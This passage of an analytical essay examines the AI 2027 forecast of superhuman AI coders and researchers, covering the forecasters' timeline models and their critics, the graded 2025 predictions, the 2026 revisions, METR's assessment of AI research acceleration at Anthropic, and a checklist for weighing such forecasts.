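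Only one of the seven, METR's time horizon at 80 percent success, is a measurement. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they consider unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. According to the AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecasters' overall views still rest only partly on the modelling.

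Lifland and Jurkovic built two forecasting models. One extends METR's trend until it reaches the required task length. It adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better AI internally than they sell. It then shortens the remaining time to account for AI's growing help with research. Repeating the calculation many times with inputs drawn from a range gives a spread of dates.

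The other model begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks that human experts have also attempted. It estimates when AI will match the best people on those tasks, then adds time for seven differences between the benchmark and real work, such as huge codebases and the lack of ready-made tests.

| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trend, April 2025 | 2027 | 2027 | – |
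| RE-Bench and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| METR's trend, revised May 2025 | 2029 | – | – |
| RE-Bench and gaps, revised May 2025 | 2030 | – | – |

The medians hide very wide ranges. Lifland's 80 percent range for the RE-Bench model ran from 2025 to beyond 2050.

Staff at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, used the RE-Bench model with their own inputs. Their median was four years later than Lifland's because their estimates for the seven gaps were larger. Their published middle estimates add up to about 75 months of progress at the 2024 pace, and Lifland's to about 42. The forecasters differ by a little over one month in total on task length and cost, the two gaps for which Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data, and by 31 months on the other five. FutureSearch's own account, *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, adds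 that it is hard to consider every factor when forecasting with a model, and both teams' overall dates are later than their models' dates.

### The premise that moves the date

In the faster-than-exponential version of METR's trend, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then

time for n doublings = T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α.

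As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total cannot exceed T/α. If T is 4.5 months and α is 0.1, the limit is 45 months. Counting from March 2025, the task length becomes infinite in December 2028, because the formula assumes hyperbolic growth, which has a singularity built in.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the physicist who writes as titotal (2025) worked this out from the code because the published description had no equation. titotal pointed out that the infinity arrives on the same date regardless of the starting task length or the requirement for a superhuman coder. The table shows how little that requirement matters across Lifland's 80 percent range. It leaves out cost, secrecy and AI's help with research.

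| Task length required | Doubling time stays at 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | September 2028 | July 2027 |
| 10 years | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1,200 years | November 2033 | August 2028 |

Lifland was so unsure of the requirement that his range spans a factor of 14,400. This uncertainty amounts to more than five years on the exponential curve and about thirteen months on the other. One Reddit user made a larger change, cutting the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although its median moved to 2035.

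The date depends much more on α. With a ten-year requirement, an α of 5 percent gives June 2029, and 15 percent gives July 2027. If each doubling takes 10 percent longer than the last, which Lifland and Jurkovic thought 10 percent likely, the date is early 2039. Yet the April version fixed α at 10 percent, while drawing most of its other inputs from a range.

### The case for the curve, and the reply

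titotal then went through the reasons for expecting the curve to bend upwards. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them than they used to. titotal showed that this points the other way. If the older models existed for months before anyone tested them, the true progress between old and new took longer than the release dates suggest.

Another reason was that people seem to find it easier to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, especially for language models, because the internet has far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones. Lifland and Jurkovic also cited the faster doublings since 2024, but these fit a new, faster exponential or a temporary burst just as well.

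The forecasters' last argument was that a sufficiently capable AI should have no limit on the length of task it can do, so its time horizon must eventually become infinite. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that an engineer who spends a quarter of a forty-year career on software does only ten years of software work. An AI that reliably managed ten-year tasks would therefore already be superhuman, even though its horizon was finite. And even if the horizon does become infinite, that could happen much later than 2028.

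In reply, the forecasters dropped the argument about release dates. They conceded that a graph they had promoted did not represent the model's typical path, and agreed that RE-Bench might not belong in the model. Lifland had meanwhile given α a range of values. The forecasters still considered their timelines model the "least bad" available and asked what titotal would use instead.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that titotal sometimes demanded too exact a fit to past data. *The practical value of flawed models* says its author had already set the probability of the upward-bending curve to about zero before reading titotal, and still found the model worth having. Both have a point. titotal showed that the forecast depended heavily on the curve's shape, which had little support. But removing the curve only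 moves Lifland's date from 2028 to 2031, which is still soon enough to be a concern. The flaw is therefore serious for anyone who needs to choose between 2027 and 2031, but minor for anyone choosing between 2030 and 2060.

The code also contained a mistake, which Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed in December 2025. They had meant to phase in AI's contribution gradually. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.1 now and will reach 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives, the factor halfway there should be 1.87, but the program used 3.06. This made the model's median date about nine months earlier. The mistake was in the code even though the group had said that hundreds of people reviewed the scenario's text. Readers who test a model by varying its inputs are assuming that the code matches its description.

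### Record and interests

In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right, and lists three errors. American restrictions on chip exports to China and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy both came earlier than he expected, and a wave of AI propaganda did not appear. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, co-authored *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so the assessment is not independent. Even so, Kokotajlo has a good record on the kind of developments covered in the scenario's first year and a half. That record includes no case of AI taking over AI research, because this had not yet happened.

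The group has an interest in being believed, because it wants AI companies to slow down and a frightening date helps to make that case. According to figures that titotal quotes, almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks. But the group's forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, when progress was slower than they expected, even though their best-known work has a year in its title. They would not have done that if they cared only about alarm.

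### Grading the first year

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the forecasters' assessment of their own work, estimates that progress in 2025 was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they put it nearer 75 percent. The estimate depends on how the predictions are averaged. The fifteen measurable predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84, but seven of them are about computing power. The forecasters averaged by category instead, which lowered their score.

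They were less strict with themselves about coding. METR's 80 percent time horizon grew at 104 percent of the pace in a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. But it grew at only 66 percent of the pace in the graph they had shared, which contained an error. An outside judge would use the graph, because most readers saw that prediction.

OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the forecast was 85 percent by the middle of 2025, and the best model scored 74.5 percent. AI's help to researchers was also far behind the forecast. Lifland explained on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that this was mostly because he had revised his estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. METR had since run a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer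 on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outsider's grading, reached a similar result. It found that the events forecast for August 2025 had essentially all happened by the end of September. A one-month delay on a five-month forecast works out to about 83 percent of the predicted pace, though this covers only the easiest part of the scenario.

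The scenario has AI advancing from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, this advance would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75 percent, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors expected growth in computing to slow, and in early 2026 they settled on a later window, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

### Later, then earlier

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
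|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 (Lifland) |
| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

The milestones differ. A company has an "automated coder" when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding. It has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. The second milestone is harder to reach, so the forecasts have moved earlier by more than the dates show.

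Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for the change in April. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, based on new measurements. He also lowered the task length required of an automated coder from three years to one, a judgement he made because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This second change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

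By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the weaknesses of the time-horizon method "huge" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They wrote that nobody knows which task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does, and that people disagree strongly about how far the curve bends. These two judgment-based inputs made the most difference in 2025. The group added estimates based on companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers.

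### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until the autumn of 2026, the published evidence suggested that AI was not yet speeding up AI research very much. That changed on 5 November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the assessment. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

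METR put the overall speed-up at about two, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Two to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7, and the ends of METR's range would give 1.2 and 2.4 by the same calculation. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

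Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. When something so unlikely appears to happen, either the model or the measurement may be wrong, and Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model. They still used it to get a new date, keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. AI's help produced an unusually early speed-up in these rare runs, so they are the wrong ones to keep if Anthropic's acceleration had another cause. The group's simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028, but several use the same data from Anthropic, so they do not confirm one another independently.

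Faster growth in the computing used for experiments is another plausible cause. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training, but not in the computing used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing for experiments. In one model Tadepalli uses, if experimental computing grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast.

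Tadepalli also distrusts Anthropic employees' reports, in informal polls, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. He calculates that even a factor of seven would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount rather than go back from the newest models to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts that into a productivity factor of about 1.3, enough to speed up overall progress by 10 to 12 percent.

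But his two explanations do not fully account for the evidence. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.11 gives about 1.4, which is within METR's overall range but below the interval for the benchmark scores. Tadepalli himself thinks AI's true contribution was somewhat larger than the survey implies. Naam adds that Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals, which is easier than leading. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that more spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

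Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports critics' doubts that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the investigation, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She has also said that the debate urgently needs much more and better evidence.

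The report is good evidence that AI research at one company has sped up, and weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. It offers almost no evidence on whether AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else. Tadepalli notes that people who expect a slow transition mostly dispute this last premise, because AI may lack data from other fields. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts much of the new evidence but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. That seems more defensible than "likely" while the decisive data remain secret.

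### Results that would change the forecast

A result helps to choose between two views only if they give it different probabilities. In odds,

new odds = old odds × P(result if the forecast is right) / P(result if it is wrong).

A reader who gives a forecast a 25 percent chance of being right holds odds of 1 to 3. A result with a 60 percent chance if the forecast is right and a 30 percent chance if it is wrong doubles those odds to 2 to 3, or 40 percent. If the result is 60 percent likely either way, the reader learns nothing about the forecast from it, however impressive it looks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* warns that this happens with benchmarks. Some people expect AGI to arrive late because they think benchmark scores mean little, so high scores will not change their minds.

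METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study that used conditional questions. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027. By answering, they committed in advance to how much such a result should matter.

*AI 2027* named several markers for the end of 2026. One was $55 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company, a figure Anthropic had reportedly passed by July. Another was AI making software research 1.9 times as fast. METR's estimate is for progress as a whole. If software accounts for half of that progress, as Jurkovic assumed for 2024, an overall factor of 1.7 implies that software research is going 2.4 times as fast, so this marker would also have been reached early.

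A third marker was an 80 percent time horizon of about three working weeks. Nobody has measured one that long. Naam cites Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used capability scores to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours, or about one working week, for the best available models. Naam finds that the original scenario's curve is more than a hundred times too high for real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, or two and a half years at the scenario's initial pace.

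OpenAI's question about headcount would be a good test of a 2027 forecast. The definition of a superhuman AI researcher implies that a company would rather lose its entire human research staff than its AI. If the forecast is right, the share of colleagues that researchers would trade for the newest models should rise steeply from 40 percent within months. If it is still near 40 percent in the summer of 2027, that should be strong evidence against an arrival that year.

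### Combining the premises

If five independent premises each have an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent, as with the five links of Kurzweil's chain. People often multiply probabilities this way to dismiss a long argument, and the result can mislead in several ways.

Premises are often linked. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is, each of five premises has a 95 percent chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 65 percent chance. Each premise still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is the average of 0.95⁵ and 0.65⁵, or 44 percent. If the premises were always either all true or all false, it would be 80 percent. Lifland and Jurkovic allow for such links in their RE-Bench model, where a simulation that draws a small value for one gap tends to draw small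 values for the others.

A step may also have more than one route to success. If either of two independent routes would be enough, and each has a 50 percent chance, both fail a quarter of the time, so the step has a 75 percent chance of succeeding. In a chain with four premises at 80 percent and one step at 50 percent, the conclusion has a 20 percent chance, and a second such route for the weak step raises it to 31 percent. But the gain is smaller if the two routes tend to fail together. If they always do, for example because both need the same scarce chips, the second route adds nothing.

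A long list of premises is weak evidence against a forecast, because a critic can lengthen any list by splitting its items. If twenty independent premises are each 95 percent likely, the chance that all of them are true is only 36 percent. Before multiplying, the reader should check that the conclusion needs each premise and ask how likely each is once the earlier ones have come true.

The opposite mistake is to leave a premise out. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance to a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027, and a 50 percent chance to AI that can do all white-collar work by the end of that year. If the second requires the first, the forecast implies a 71 percent chance that the second will follow the first within months. METR's report provides no support for that number.

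The same arithmetic applies to sceptics' arguments. If five independent obstacles each have a 20 percent chance of preventing a singularity, the probability that at least one does is 67 percent. If the obstacles are linked as in the example above, the probability falls to 56 percent. If all five come down to a shortage of data, they are closer to one reason for doubt than to five.

### A checklist for both kinds of forecast

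*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) replies to *AI 2027* with a forecast that, by the end of 2027, nothing "particularly scary" will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". The forecast has a clear date, but its terms are vague. Under METR's estimate, AI might already be meaningfully self-improving, or it might not be, since people are still in charge of the research. The author also admits to having imagined gloating at Christmas 2027, which suggests some personal interest in the outcome.

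The same questions apply to this forecast and to Kokotajlo's:

1. What exactly will happen, or fail to happen, by what date and with what probability? Who decides, and on what evidence?
2. Which premises does the conclusion need? A forecast of a singularity needs one complete route, and a forecast of none has to block them all.
3. Which premises has someone measured, which extend a trend, and which are somebody's judgement?
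4. Which premise changes the date or the probability most, and what happens at each end of its plausible range?
5. Do the premises tend to hold or fail together? Does any step, or any obstacle, have a substitute?
6. How have the forecaster's earlier predictions of this kind turned out, and who graded them?
7. What does the forecaster gain if people believe the forecast, and who controls the data behind it?
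8. Which result within the next year would change the forecaster's mind, in which direction and by how much?
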